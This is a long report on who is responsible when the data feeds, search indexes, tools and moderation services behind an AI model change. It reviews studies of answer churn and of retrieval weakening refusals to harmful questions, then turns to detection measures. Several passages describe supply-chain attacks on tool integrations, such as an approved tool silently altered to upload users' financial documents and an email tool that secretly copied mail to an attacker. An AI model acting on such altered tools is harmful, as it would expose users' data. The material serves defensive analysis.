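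Someone also has to collect the signals. The charity has its clients' stories, the firm has the logs, and the data company has the release notes, but any one of these might look unremarkable alone. Percy and d'Avila Garcez say their scheme needs, among other conditions, an institution that can gather such signals and act on them. They warn that without these conditions, monitoring could become fragmented or just for show. For benefits advice, a national ombudsman might do this.

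### Who pays the residents

The main objection to dividing responsibility is that the injured person may end up with nobody to sue. A resident who lost two months of help with rent could hear from the data company that its figures were right, from the software firm that its comparison was right until someone changed the figures, and from the city that it relied on specialists. If each is liable only for its own part and can defend that part, the resident may recover much less than the whole loss.

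The proposals don't remove this difficulty. Blycha and colleagues acknowledge that their contracts allocate losses only among the companies that sign them, and that an outsider who is harmed has to rely on the general law. In Jotwell, an online journal that reviews legal scholarship, a reviewer of Cobbe and colleagues' paper goes further, writing that it may be impossible to identify which company, or even which combination of companies, caused a given output.

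The usual reply is *joint and several liability*, under which an injured person may claim the full amount from any liable party, and that party can then seek contributions from the others. The EU's product liability directive works this way, although it wouldn't cover residents who lost only money. Jotwell's reviewer lists joint and several liability among the older legal models that remain useful for AI, along with market share liability. Under market share liability, companies that sold the same harmful product pay in proportion to their sales when nobody can tell whose item did the damage. This model suits the problem less well because the companies in a supply chain make different things.

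Joint liability determines how much a resident can collect from each liable party, but it doesn't make anyone liable. If a court finds that all three took reasonable care, the resident still gets nothing. To guarantee compensation in that case, a law would have to name a party that pays first even if it wasn't at fault. The city is the obvious candidate, since residents know who it is and it is unlikely to disappear. It is also the party that would be responsible under the Downstream Principle.

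Public bodies have tried to avoid responsibility for the AI systems they use. Reed and colleagues describe how the Dutch tax authority used an automated scoring system that marked thousands of benefit applicants from certain minorities as suspected fraudsters. The tax authority argued that no human had decided to discriminate and blamed a poorly understood AI model. The Dutch data protection authority rejected this argument and insisted that an organisation takes on a responsibility when it deploys such a system and uses its output.

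Paying first is only fair if the payer can really recover the money. Suppose 300 residents lost $800 each, or $240,000 in total, and a court puts 50% of the responsibility on the data company, 30% on the software firm and 20% on the city. The city pays everyone. Its contract makes the software firm answerable for the suppliers the firm chose, so the city recovers $192,000 and bears its own 20%. The firm then claims $120,000 from the data company, but their contract caps the data company's liability at $12,000. The firm ends up paying $180,000, which is 75% of the loss for 30% of the responsibility. In general, a party with a share *s* of a loss *L* bears

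$$sL + U$$

where *U* is the amount that others owe it and it can't collect. Here that is $72,000 plus $108,000. A court can divide responsibility as finely as it likes, but most of the loss will still fall on whichever company sits just below the cap. Anyone who favours divided responsibility therefore has good reason to favour legal limits on these caps.

The other duties are easier to divide. The data company can explain the switch, the software firm can correct the comparison, and the city can reopen the claims of the people it turned away. The fourth view is the most convincing account of who should explain and repair a failure, regardless of who should pay for it.

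### How much depends on a few companies

Duties are easier to divide among a few large suppliers than among thousands of small ones. Cen and colleagues mapped the AI industry and found that, among 3,677 companies with established ties to one another, the best-connected 10% held 80% of the connections.

| Type of tie | Companies | Share held by top 10% | Gini coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| All ties | 3,677 | 80.0% | 0.835 |
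| Computing and hardware | 740 | 85.5% | 0.881 |
| Models | 1,204 | 84.6% | 0.873 |
| Data | 559 | 71.1% | 0.764 |

Data ties are the least concentrated of these, but about 56 companies still hold 71% of them. This category includes companies that label data or create artificial data for training models. Scale AI, for example, has prepared or labelled training data for Microsoft, OpenAI, Google and Meta. This work differs from sending income limits to a city's adviser, and the map has no separate category for live feeds.

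The figures probably reflect publicity as well as dependence. Cen and colleagues started their search from 36 large model providers and used public documents, mostly in English. They counted a relationship once for each month in which a document reported it, so a famous partnership counts for more than a little-reported contract that a hospital can't do without. Within these limits, their data are fairly accurate. When they checked 50 of the relationships by hand, 45 were right in every detail, four had sources they could no longer check, and one had the wrong status.

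Dividing responsibility is easier to enforce if a few dozen companies supply much of the market, because a regulator can require notice and version histories from them without pursuing every volunteer. Cobbe and colleagues think the largest providers, primarily Amazon, Microsoft and Google, deserve particular attention. One provider can appear at several points in the same chain, for instance by hosting the clinic's app and also running the service the app calls, so a chain that seems to have five independent companies may depend on one.

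But large suppliers also write the contracts, including the liability caps that stop smaller companies from recovering their losses. Jotwell's reviewer adds that rules aimed at large suppliers could entrench them, since they can afford compliance costs that would keep a new competitor out.

The map also probably won't show concentration within a small market. The data company in the invented case has few reported ties and would rank near the bottom, yet it might supply every city in the country. The FCA's Mills Review of AI in retail finance, which Reed and colleagues quote, warns that a change in a shared data source can affect many firms at once without being visible within any one of them. If fifty cities use the same feed, each may see only a slight rise in refusals in March. The data company could see that all fifty received the new figures on the same day, but it wouldn't know what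 their advisers told people.

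## How much answers change when only the source changes

All four views assume that a changed source can change an AI system's answers often enough to matter. The clinic in the earlier example could not tell whether its yearly risk was 1% or 4%, and a manufacturer or insurer that offers to take on that risk also needs to know how large it is.

The effect of a changed source is hard to measure because a language model often answers the same question differently. If a researcher asks about paracetamol in March and again in April and gets different answers, the publisher may have edited its page, the developer may have updated the model, or the answers may have varied by chance. A good test has to keep the model the same and measure how much its answers vary when the source has not changed.

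### An index that grew sevenfold

Jingjie Ning and Xueqi Li of Carnegie Mellon University ran such a test in August 2026 and described it in *Same Agent, Different Answers*. They call their method the Snapshot Compatibility Audit, where a *snapshot* is the whole system, including its sources, at one moment. Their two snapshots used the same model (DeepSeek's V4-Flash), instructions and search method, and differed only in how many web pages the search could reach.

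Ning and Li took 400 questions from Natural Questions, a standard set of real search queries, and searched for relevant pages in FineWeb, a large collection of web text that was already divided into seven parts. The search covered one part in the first snapshot and all seven in the second. For each question the search picked eight documents, and the model received up to 1,200 characters of each. The model answered every question twice in each snapshot, with the same eight documents both times, so any difference between those two answers came from the model alone. A DeepSeek model, which was not told which snapshot the answers came from, then judged which ones meant the same thing.

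*Excess answer churn* is the disagreement between answers from two snapshots, minus the disagreement between two answers from the same snapshot:

$$\text{excess churn} = d_{\text{between}} - d_{\text{within}}$$

Answers disagreed 21.125% of the time when they came from different snapshots and 10.875% of the time when they came from the same snapshot, a difference of 10.25 percentage points (95% confidence interval 7.2 to 13.4). Without subtracting the same-snapshot rate, the larger index would have seemed to cause about twice as much change as it did.

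Subtracting the disagreement between answers from the same snapshot matters even more if two answers count as the same only when their wording matches. On that test, 81.2% of pairs from different snapshots disagreed, compared with 74.8% of pairs from the same snapshot, an excess of 6.4 points. Someone who compared the text of answers from before and after an update would think that four in five had changed, when most of the difference was rewording that happens even without an update.

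Excess churn is the rate at which old and new answers disagree, minus the average rate at which answers within the same snapshot disagree. It is therefore different from the share of questions whose answers changed. Suppose the model always answered "A" to a question before the update, and now answers "A" half the time and "B" half the time. An old answer and a new one disagree 50% of the time. Two old answers never disagree and two new ones disagree half the time, so the average within a snapshot is 25%. The excess for that question is 25 points, although half the new answers are different. A question that switches completely from "A" to "B" has an excess of 100 points.

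For 40 of the 400 questions, the two answers in the first snapshot agreed with each other, the two in the second agreed with each other, and neither old answer agreed with either new one. These stable reversals account for 10 of the 10.25 points. The larger index therefore replaced about one answer in ten and left most of the others unchanged, rather than changing every answer slightly. If a clinic's assistant behaved like this, most patients would notice nothing after an update, but everyone who asked one of the affected questions would probably get the new answer.

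Some reversals were improvements. When asked who plays Jill Bigelow in the television series *Line of Duty*, the model gave a "don't know" answer with the small index and correctly named Polly Walker with the large one. In other cases the question was ambiguous. One question, about the top three in the Grand National, did not specify a year. The model listed the horses from 2013 with the small index and those from 2019 with the large one.

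### Why accuracy hides the change

Accuracy fell by only 1.5 points, from 16.6% to 15.1%. Both figures are low because an answer had to match a reference answer exactly, so a correct but wordy answer could fail. Ning and Li broke the change down over 800 comparisons, two for each question. In 46 of them, the answer stopped matching the reference, and in 34 it started matching. That is a net loss of 12 out of 800, or 1.5 points, although the result changed in 80 comparisons. In another 155, one non-matching answer replaced another, which doesn't affect accuracy.

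A software firm that tests its product by its average score could rebuild its index, see a drop of about a point and release the new version in good faith, even though one answer in ten had reversed. In 35 of the 40 stable reversals, none of the four answers matched the reference, so those 35 would not have affected the firm's accuracy figures.

Comparing only the first and last versions can also miss changes. Ning and Li tested an intermediate three-part index and found 12 questions whose answers reversed at both steps. For six of those, the second reversal restored the original answer, so users who asked in between would have got a different one.

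The result is partly reassuring, because 79% of the model's answers kept the same meaning even though it received almost entirely different documents. On average, only 1.19 of the eight documents from the small index were also among the eight from the large one. Most facts appear on many pages, and the model can state some of them without any documents. An edit to the clinic's leaflets could do more damage than this result suggests, because a small library may have only one page on paracetamol and alcohol.

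### How far the result extends

Ning and Li repeated the test with 200 trivia questions from TriviaQA. Disagreement was 5.375% between snapshots and 3.25% within them, an excess of only 2.125 points, and there were five stable reversals. Accuracy rose by 1.25 points. The effect may be smaller because the model could already answer most of these questions. Without documents, it matched the reference answer for 68% of the trivia questions but only 18% of the search queries.

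They also gave 100 of the original questions to a larger DeepSeek model, V4-Pro. The excess was 8.75 points, compared with 9.25 for V4-Flash on the same questions, and accuracy rose by 3 points. That is too few questions to show whether larger models are steadier, but there is no sign that the problem disappears.

An OpenAI model rechecked a sample of the judgments and agreed with 95.7% of them, but no human checked any. Both answering models came from DeepSeek, all the questions were factual and in English, and the seven parts of the index were always added in the same order. The index grew in a laboratory rather than over time, so nobody edited or deleted pages. It also wasn't very good for these questions, since V4-Flash was more accurate without it. A firm that had chosen its documents carefully might get a different result.

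The audit did not measure harm, and Ning and Li warn against treating excess churn as a substitute for it. The clinic can't use the 10.25 points directly as its *p*, the yearly chance of a harm it must pay for. To estimate *p* from them, it would need to know how many of its questions concern safety, how often the new answer is worse, and how often a patient acts on it.

*EverydayBench* (2026) did roughly the reverse of the audit, keeping the answers fixed while the sources changed. Its 77 tasks ask AI agents to do ordinary online work, and a judging program checks each claim against the live web page that the agent cited. The researchers saved one set of results and scored it again 20 and 30 days later. The score depended on when it was judged, and because the saved answers could not change, the researchers attribute the differences to the web. The judging program was consistent, with five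 scorings of the same run ranging only from 85.5% to 86.3%. Some of the changes must be harmless, since a good assistant should give the new price or opening time. But an answer can become wrong after someone has received it, even if nobody has changed the AI system.

### Whether retrieval weakens refusals

Most research on retrieval and safety compares a model that has documents with the same model without them. This comparison can show that documents affect a model's refusals, but not what happens when one of those documents changes.

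*RAG LLMs are Not Safer* (An, Zhang and Dredze, 2025) tested eleven models on 5,592 harmful questions, both from the models' own knowledge and with five paragraphs from Wikipedia. Eight of the eleven gave unsafe answers markedly more often with the paragraphs. Llama-3-8B's rate of unsafe answers, for example, rose from 0.3% to 9.2%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the most robust, with very low rates in every condition.

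Dangerous information in the paragraphs does not fully explain the unsafe answers. Only 5.3% of the sets contained any, and Llama-3-8B still gave unsafe answers to 7.9% of questions when the paragraphs were safe. Sometimes it put harmless information to a harmful use, and sometimes it added dangerous details from its own knowledge, despite instructions to use only the documents. An and colleagues suspect that requests to summarise sources don't resemble the requests that developers train models to refuse.

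When the paragraphs were unsafe, the figure rose from 7.9% to 31.5%. The unsafe paragraphs turned up mostly for questions about malicious software, so the two figures come from different mixes of questions. Some of the increase may be due to models answering malware questions more readily than other questions, rather than to the sources becoming dangerous.

In *Safety Degradation in AI Agents* (also circulated as *Information retrieval induced safety degradation in AI agents*), Yu, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) tested five small models without retrieval, with Wikipedia and with the open web. They used four sets of questions, two that invite stereotyped answers and two that ask for harmful help. Averaged over all models and question sets, their figures give a refusal rate of 87% without retrieval, 66% with Wikipedia and 63% with the web. Their bias scores, which run from 1 (most stereotyped)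 to 5 (best), average 4.1 without retrieval and 3.1 with either source.

Nearly all of the decline in safety that Yu, Stroebl and colleagues report happens when a model first gets any retrieval, though they describe safety as declining as access to outside material widens. Replacing Wikipedia with the whole web, a far bigger change than most suppliers will ever make, changed the average refusal rate by about three percentage points. Some individual shifts were larger. On one of the bias tests, Qwen2.5-3B refused 79% of the time with Wikipedia and 58% with the web.

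A further experiment with Llama 3.2 supports this. A single retrieved document caused most of the decline, and neither more documents nor a more accurate search made it much worse. The decline may be partly due to the model's instructions, which were to search and then answer. Adding an instruction to consider ethics first raised the average refusal rate with Wikipedia from 66% to 75%, still well below 87%.

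These results bear on who should be responsible. If retrieval itself weakens refusals, whatever the documents contain, then the weakness is present when the product goes on sale, and the manufacturer could find it with an ordinary test. If the contents matter more, a system could pass that test and become unsafe later because somebody added a page.

### One more document

A newer experiment separates the two explanations by varying the documents given to the models. In *RAG-Safety-Bench*, Indira Saravanan and Fraser (2026) wrote harmful questions whose answers appear on Wikipedia and gave 346 of them to five models. Each model answered with no documents, with a set that included the answer, with a set on the same topic that lacked the answer, and with unrelated documents on safe subjects. The researchers chose the documents, so a poor search could not make a model look safer than it was.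 The table gives the share of harmful questions that each model answered correctly, where a lower share is safer.

| Model | No documents | Answer included | Same topic, no answer | Unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 25.7% | 74.9% | 8.7% | 2.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 6.4% | 41.3% | 4.3% | 0.3% |
| Ministral-3-8B | 26.0% | 90.7% | 18.8% | 0.9% |
| Phi-4-14B | 10.4% | 41.0% | 12.7% | 3.2% |
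| Qwen-2.5-7B | 15.9% | 82.9% | 17.3% | 2.3% |

The difference between the third and fourth columns is the closest this research comes to measuring how a changed source affects safety. The model and the question stay the same, and the main difference is whether the documents include the one with the answer. Including that document raised the share of correct harmful answers by 28 percentage points (Phi) to 72 percentage points (Ministral).

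When the documents were unrelated, the models often declined because they couldn't find the answer, not because they recognised the request as dangerous. A firm that saw its assistant decline in testing would therefore have no warning that it might comply once a publisher added a relevant article.

The table measures only whether answers were correct, but Indira Saravanan and Fraser also had three automated judges rate whether each answer was harmful. Fewer answers were rated harmful than correct, partly because the judges passed some that they probably should have flagged, typically about historical events and nonviolent crimes. Every model gave harmful answers most often when the documents contained the answer. When the documents were only on the same topic, Gemma, Llama and Ministral were about as safe as with no documents, or safer, while Phi was slightly less safe and Qwen clearly less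 safe. So the finding that safe documents can produce unsafe answers held up, but strongly in only one of the five models.

This favours the explanation based on contents, at least for these models. It is also consistent with the small difference between Wikipedia and the web, because replacing one huge general source with another rarely changes whether the model gets the particular page that answers a dangerous question, but a single new article can. Ning and Li's reversals had a similar pattern, with most answers unaffected and a few replaced outright.

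The researchers tested only small models, and ran the test once. They left out commercial models because the questions would have violated the companies' terms of service. They also left out medical and legal advice, because what counts as unsafe there depends heavily on context. The benchmark therefore excludes the clinic's question about paracetamol, but it covers suicide and self-harm, where Ministral and Qwen became noticeably more dangerous when they were given the answer.

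Two other studies come closer to testing change over time. *Detecting Is Not Resolving* (Yu, Xing and colleagues, 2026) inserted misleading documents at different points in four-turn conversations about subjects such as health and finance. Once the model had to reconcile the conflicting documents, misleading ones that had arrived late did about as much damage as those present from the start. Models often acknowledged the contradiction but still recommended something dangerous. The automated judges agreed poorly with humans and overestimated the danger, so the pattern is more reliable than the percentages. *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) found that some safe responses became unsafe as an agent retrieved records of its earlier tasks, even when the records were harmless. However, those records were the agent's own rather than an outside company's.

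### Moderation services

There is direct evidence that moderation services change over time, because researchers can save a text and have a service score it again later. In the best-known example, rescoring texts with Perspective API in 2023 roughly halved the number classed as toxic.

Pozzobon and colleagues also examined how the new scores affected comparisons between AI models. They rescored saved outputs from the 37 models in HELM, a public benchmark that had been running for less than six months and ranked models partly by how often they produced toxic text. Thirteen models got a different score, and the ranking changed in 24 places. One OpenAI model moved from 35th to 23rd, where first place is the least toxic, although its outputs had not changed.

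Another example is UDDIA, a method for making models less toxic. Its developers reported an average worst-case toxicity of 33.2%. When Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the same text a few months later, they got 23.6% and found no announcement from the service that would explain such a large drop.

Perspective API is about to close. In preparation, Hartmann and colleagues have published its scores for 5.9 million pieces of text from 77 datasets. Researchers can compare a replacement service with those scores, but once the API closes, nobody will be able to score a new text or repeat an old measurement.

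Newer evidence on dedicated moderation services is scarce. *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (2026), a survey of the field, still relies on the 2023 rescoring for its example of scores that changed over time. *Lost in Moderation* (2025), by Hartmann and colleagues, audited five commercial services but compared them with one another, not with their own earlier scores. It also criticises the "omni-moderation-latest" setting in OpenAI's free service because the model behind that name may change. To measure such a change, a customer would need scores saved from before it.

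More recent evidence comes from language models used as judges, to grade essays or check other models' answers. Like moderation services, they turn a text into a score or label. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) compared how older and newer versions of such judges graded the same essays. All five updates changed how severe the judge was. The direction varied, even between successive versions of the same model, so a customer couldn't have corrected for the next update by assuming that new versions are always a little stricter. The judges' agreement score also clearly moved in four of the five cases, although the researchers had expected that it might stay the same while severity shifted.

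Those updates had new version numbers, so a customer could have known about them. But a customer who notices a change may still have to accept it. During the work on *OneDayAgent* (2026), an AI agent for long tasks, the model used to grade the agent became unavailable. The grading model's successor scored the same saved run at 77.27% instead of 80.39%.

An appendix to *QuantiBias* (2026) describes the closest case to a quiet change. A Gemini model labelled 150 answers according to whether they endorsed a biased claim. A day later it labelled some of them differently, although the researchers had changed nothing. The software connecting them to Gemini had probably updated itself, and they later switched off its automatic updates. Ordinary variation was an unlikely explanation, because a Claude model that relabelled the same answers gave the same label as before 95.3% of the time.

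Shifts of a few points therefore seem common for users of a moderation service, and much larger ones have happened. None of these studies counted how many answers a deployer blocked or released as a result.

### Tools

ProbeID called tools repeatedly over 77 days and found that some changed their replies. It did not measure how those changes affected AI systems' answers to users. If an interaction checker starts returning "minor" instead of "moderate", a cautious model might keep the warning and another might drop it.

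*MATRIX* (2025) gives a rough idea of how much unstable tools can affect results. It ran the same agent five times on a set of tasks that required tools. The agent answered 63.26% correctly on average, with a standard deviation of 4.78 percentage points. The paper attributes the variation mainly to Google's search, which sometimes failed or reordered its results, and to an OpenAI model, which sometimes timed out or replied differently. It doesn't separate the effects of these two outside services.

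The variation in *MATRIX* occurred between repeated runs, without any lasting change in a source. A fair test of a tool update has to subtract this variation, just as Ning and Li subtracted the model's own variation. They saved their search results, so they could ignore variation in the search. To test a live tool, a researcher would have to repeat the whole process, including the tool call, several times before and after the update.

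Researchers have mostly tried to remove such changes from their tests. *LiveMCPBench* (2025) explains that most benchmarks for tool use rely on simulated tools because the real ones are unstable. *StableToolBench* (2024) sorted the real tools in an earlier benchmark into those that worked, those that were unavailable and those that denied access, then disabled up to half of the working ones to see how performance suffered. This is sensible for comparing models fairly, but it treats a changed tool as a broken one. The clinic's software can be written to notice when a broken checker returns an error, but a checker that returns a different, valid rating gives no such signal. Nobody has measured how often that alters an assistant's advice.

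### Contested topics

Even less is known about how much answers change on politics and other contested subjects. *Factual Yet One-Sided* (2026) describes a plausible mechanism. The more closely a model follows the documents it retrieves, the more likely its answer is to reflect their balance of opinion. The answer can therefore be lopsided even if every document is accurate. NewsGuard's audit of disguised partisan sites did not test this.

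*Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms* (Vasilyev, 2026) reports the most relevant long-running test. In the weeks before the 2026 US midterm elections, Vasilyev asked five chatbot configurations from three companies to rate 40 actions by recent presidents, twice a day for 30 days, on a scale from −5 (very harmful to the country in the long run) to +5. The chatbots could search the web, so their ratings might have changed with the news.

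The answers barely changed over time. For most of the chatbots, the average difference between answers 25 days apart was 0.06 to 0.14 points larger than between answers one day apart. Answers from consecutive days differed by 0.08 to 0.20 points more than two answers to an identical list did, so shuffling the list of actions each day probably had at least as large an effect. For every chatbot except Mistral's, waiting 25 days changed a judgment less than switching to another company's chatbot did.

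The larger shifts came from the services themselves. Mistral moved its users to a new version of its chatbot in the middle of the month, and the average strength of the chatbot's judgments, ignoring whether they were positive or negative, fell from 3.20 to 2.50. Claude Opus 5 was much more neutral on five days in September, when it scored 8% or 14% of the actions as zero, depending on the setting, compared with at most 2.5% on other days. Vasilyev does not know what caused this temporary change.

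This suggests that, for consumer chatbots, a provider's own changes can easily outweigh a month of changes on the web. But the test favoured stability. The most recent action on the list was from January 2026, more than half a year before the first question, so the models had probably learned about most of the listed actions in training. A chatbot that answers questions about a bill introduced last week has to rely much more on what it finds. Vasilyev cites two longer studies. Nogueira and colleagues questioned three chatbots weekly for 36 weeks and found a small drift to the right, often when a company released a new model. The other study followed twelve models through the 2024 US election season and found some sudden shifts with no known cause. A changed source might explain some of these shifts, but neither study was designed to test this.

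No study has yet kept the model fixed, changed a publisher's pages on a subject such as abortion or immigration, and counted how many answers change. Ning and Li's method could do this with two saved copies of the same library. Judging whether an answer has changed would be the hard part. It is easy to tell whether two names for a Star Destroyer match, but two paragraphs about abortion can contain the same facts and leave a reader with different impressions. Researchers would have to decide in advance which differences count.

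## Whether a change can be noticed at the source

It is fairer to hold a party responsible for a change if that party could have noticed it. A source usually knows about its own changes, but the clinic and the software firm know about them only if they watch what their sources send. Some sources are much easier to watch than others. Watching these inputs can reveal a change before any patient gets a worse answer.

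### An index full of old cases

Zhang and colleagues describe a hypothetical legal assistant that searches an index of court decisions. A faulty data pipeline replaces a large share of the index's current precedents with outdated case law. Nobody tracks the index's versions or refresh dates, so nobody notices the change, and the assistant cites decisions that are no longer good law.

Zhang and colleagues recommend giving each state of an index a version number, recording when each refresh happened, logging what every update adds and removes, and looking for sudden jumps. They argue for these measures without testing them.

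The dates of the decisions would be more useful than the refresh date, which would only show that the index was updated last night. If the newest decision was a week old before the refresh and four years old after it, something has gone wrong. The log would also show thousands of decisions disappearing at once. A short program could check both every night, so the assistant's operator would have little excuse for missing the fault.

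Keeping dated copies lets staff see exactly what changed and return to an earlier version. The copies take up little storage. If a clinic has 2,000 leaflets of 10 kilobytes each, saving all of them every night for a year takes about 7 gigabytes. The clinic may need the publisher's permission to keep copies.

*VersionRAG* (2025) describes a system that makes the old versions searchable too. It stores successive versions of a corpus and records what changed between them. In tests on software and legal documents it reached 94.4% accuracy, and on the software questions it beat ordinary retrieval by 27 to 54 percentage points. Those questions were about documents that exist in several versions, so the gain would probably be smaller for everyday questions. But someone investigating a complaint could use such a system to find out what a leaflet advised in March.

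### What a fingerprint check catches

A *fingerprint*, or hash, is a code that changes whenever a text does, like the digests in Blycha and colleagues' proposed register. When the clinic's software firm approves a leaflet or a tool's description, its software stores the text's fingerprint. Every night the software fetches the current text, calculates its fingerprint and compares it with the stored one. If they differ, someone at the firm checks what changed.

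| Change | Result of the check |
|---|---|
| The publisher lowers a dose in a leaflet | Alarm |
| The publisher updates the year in a leaflet's footer | Alarm, but a false one |
| The vendor rewrites a tool's description | Alarm |
| The vendor downgrades a drug pair from "moderate" to "minor" | No alarm |
| The search company reorders its results | No alarm |
| Live search finds a page for the first time | Nothing to compare |

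The firm can reduce false alarms by fingerprinting the passages the model receives instead of whole pages. Zhang and colleagues suggest logging each fingerprint with the passage's source and rank. The firm could also use the ranks to detect when the search company has reordered its results.

The downgraded rating is harder to detect because the tool's description and its fingerprint stay the same. The firm could ask the checker about the same drug pairs every night and compare the ratings, much as *ProbeID* did with other tools. But a checker that covers 2,000 drugs has almost 2 million possible pairs, so the firm could test only a few hundred common ones and would miss changes to the rest. The vendor can compare its old database with its new one, which is a strong reason to make it responsible for announcing such changes.

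With live search, the firm can't take a fingerprint of a page that the assistant has never retrieved. If the page now lists a maximum paracetamol dose of 8 grams, the firm has no record that it listed 4 grams last week. The firm can store a fingerprint from then on, but the first patient has already received the wrong dose. The firm couldn't have known about that edit, though it knew its product would use pages nobody had checked.

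Even when a fingerprint check would work, many programs don't do one. According to *ETDI* (2025), a paper on securing MCP tools, standard client programs typically don't fetch and verify a tool's full definition again after the user has approved it. In the paper's example, the provider of a tool called "Daily Wallpaper v1.0" keeps the name and version number but changes the tool so that it searches the user's documents for financial keywords and uploads the matches.

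*MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of threats to MCP systems, adds that the protocol gives clients no built-in way to verify that a tool has not changed since it was approved. The paper recommends storing fingerprints, requiring fresh approval for new versions and keeping a permanent log of changes. It also warns that a server can load code from elsewhere while running. An attacker who replaces that code changes what the tool does without touching the package the deployer approved.

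OpenAI's moderation service examines the inputs and outputs of tool calls when they appear in a conversation. It doesn't examine the tools' names or descriptions, so it won't detect a change to either.

An alarm is also only useful if someone can judge the change. *Securing Agentic AI* describes postmark-mcp, an email tool that behaved correctly for fifteen releases before its developer added a line that secretly copied every outgoing email to an attacker. Checking the package's fingerprint would have flagged the bad release as new, but it would also have flagged each harmless release before it. After a dozen false alarms, a busy firm might well have approved the next release without reading the code.

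Checking the vendor's version label takes even less effort than checking fingerprints. A reply from OpenAI's moderation service includes the name of the model that produced the scores. An older example in a developer forum thread, *Choose the latest Moderation model*, shows the label "text-moderation-007". The clinic's software can record the label and raise an alarm when it changes. But this works only if the vendor changes the label whenever it changes the model, and the wallpaper tool shows how a dishonest vendor could leave the label unchanged.

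### Alarms on the mix of sources

A firm can also watch where the retrieved text comes from. Zhang and colleagues suggest an immediate alert if a large fraction of it, such as 80%, comes from new or unverified sources, though the right figure would depend on the system.

The clinic's assistant gives its model three passages per question. If the alarm applies to single answers, it can go off only when all three passages are new or unverified, because two out of three is 67%, which is below the threshold. One new article at the top of the results would not trigger it, but in *RAG-Safety-Bench* a single document was often enough to make a small model give a harmful answer. The alarm might also miss the outdated case law, since those decisions could have come from the legal assistant's usual supplier.

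Lowering the threshold would catch more of these cases but produce many more false alarms. When the index grew sevenfold in *Same Agent, Different Answers*, all 400 questions got a different set of documents, yet most answers kept their meaning. An alarm for any change in the documents would have gone off 400 times, and only 40 of those would have been for stable reversals.

Measuring the mix over a whole day probably works better. If 10% of the assistant's passages normally come from the open web and the figure rises to 40%, someone should find out why. The reason may be harmless, such as a new library that the clinic added on purpose. But a daily check takes very little work, and it will occasionally reveal that a supplier's feed has stopped working and the assistant has been searching the web instead.

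### Staying on a fixed version

*Pinning* means using a fixed version of a source until someone approves a newer one. It prevents a harmful edit from reaching patients overnight, but it also delays corrections.

Suppose a publisher makes *g* helpful corrections and *b* harmful changes a year. If the clinic pins its leaflets, a reviewer takes *d* days to approve each correction and rejects every harmful change. If the clinic doesn't pin them, each harmful change goes unnoticed for *u* days. Assuming that an old error is as dangerous as a new one, pinning is safer when

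$$g d < b u$$

As an invented example, a publisher makes ten corrections and one harmful change in a year, and nobody notices the harmful change for 60 days. An unpinned library then has bad advice on one page for 60 days. A pinned library keeps each error until a reviewer approves the correction. Counting each page separately, that adds up to 30 days of bad advice if each review takes three days, and 300 days if each takes a month. With month-long reviews, the clinic would have been safer without pinning. Real publishers of medical guidance presumably also correct far more errors than they introduce, so a clinic that pins its leaflets needs a fast reviewer.

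Zhang and colleagues recommend measuring how long the old text stays in the system after a correction, which is close to *d*. They also suggest extra freshness checks for subjects that change quickly, including medicine. The clinic could pin its leaflets on how to prepare for a scan, but let urgent drug warnings through at once and review them the same day.

A deployer can pin documents it stores and tools it runs itself, but on a hosted service it can pin only what the provider allows. Perspective API users could never stay on a fixed version, and Hartmann and colleagues want any successor to document and version every design decision. That would at least let researchers and customers know which version of the scorer produced a result.

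### What the main providers promise

OpenAI's clearest promises are about retiring models. It promises at least six months' notice for generally available models and three months for specialised ones, but preview models may get as little as two weeks. It can move faster for safety or compliance reasons. It emails customers who are using the model and publishes the shutdown date in a form that software can read. But on October 14, 2026, it gave three months' notice instead of six when it announced that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 would shut down on January 14, 2027.

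These periods don't apply to a service that stays available but starts returning different results. For moderation scores, OpenAI gives only a general warning that policies may need recalibration. OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026), an information sheet from June, still describes the model released in September 2024, so the model may not have changed in the 20 months between. Requesting the model by its dated name, where the service accepts it, is safer than requesting "omni-moderation-latest".

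The maintainers of the common standard for tools announced in a blog post (Model Context Protocol, 2026) that they will wait at least twelve months between marking a protocol feature as outdated and removing it. This promise covers only the format of the calls, so each vendor can still change its tool's replies at any time. The protocol's July 2026 revision also lets a server specify how long its list of tools stays current, so that the deployer's software can fetch the list again when that time runs out.

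A hospital that connects a drug-interaction checker to ChatGPT has more protection if it adds the checker as a custom server. According to OpenAI's *Connecting custom MCP servers in ChatGPT*, ChatGPT keeps a "frozen" snapshot of the tools that an administrator approved. Later changes to the tools' definitions take effect only after an administrator reviews and publishes them. On the Enterprise and Edu plans, ChatGPT shows the administrator what changed. But OpenAI doesn't alert administrators when a tool needs review, so they have to check for themselves or wait until calls start to fail.

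If the hospital gets the checker from OpenAI's public directory instead, OpenAI reviews changes to it. According to OpenAI's *Upload and submit your plugin*, the company scans each server daily, and eligible changes go live once they pass automated checks. If a change to an existing tool fails, the previously approved description stays in use. This is quicker than waiting for an administrator, but an automated check can't be relied on to detect that a reworded description will stop the model from calling the checker for paracetamol.

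Neither arrangement prevents the tool's replies from changing. In a developer forum thread, *Clarification on MCP Server URL and Versioning During ChatGPT App Update Submission*, someone who appears to work for OpenAI explains that submitting an app locks its list of tools, but that "all actual tool calls still make their way to your live server". The checker's ratings could therefore change while the hospital's approved description of it stays the same.

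Hosted search offers some control over where the text comes from. OpenAI's *Web search* describes a default mode that uses the live internet and a "cached" mode that uses only saved pages. A deployer can also restrict searches to as many as 100 websites, but the owners of those sites can still edit their pages. Amazon's service uses saved pages by default, according to AWS's *Web search*. In both cases the provider holds the saved copy, so the clinic can't treat it as a version of its own.

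Microsoft's *Web search* says that its tool relies on Bing under separate terms of use. If a clinic has negotiated notice of changes in its main Microsoft contract, that clause may not cover search results. None of these search arrangements commits the provider to warning the clinic before results change.

### Who can afford to watch

Even a small software firm can use fingerprints, version labels and daily counts, but reading the changes takes more time. If 5% of 2,000 leaflets change in a month and a pharmacist needs ten minutes for each, the work takes about 17 hours. A clinic with four doctors would struggle to do this every month. A manufacturer that supplies the same library to 200 clinics can do the work once, while the clinics would need more than 3,300 hours a month to do it separately. The manufacturer is therefore usually easier to blame than the clinic if an edited leaflet goes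 unnoticed.

Advance notice requires little of the buyer, but probably only a large customer can negotiate it. When a rating or score changes, the vendor may be the only party that could have known in time. The clinic and its manufacturer would have to find out about the change from the assistant's answers.

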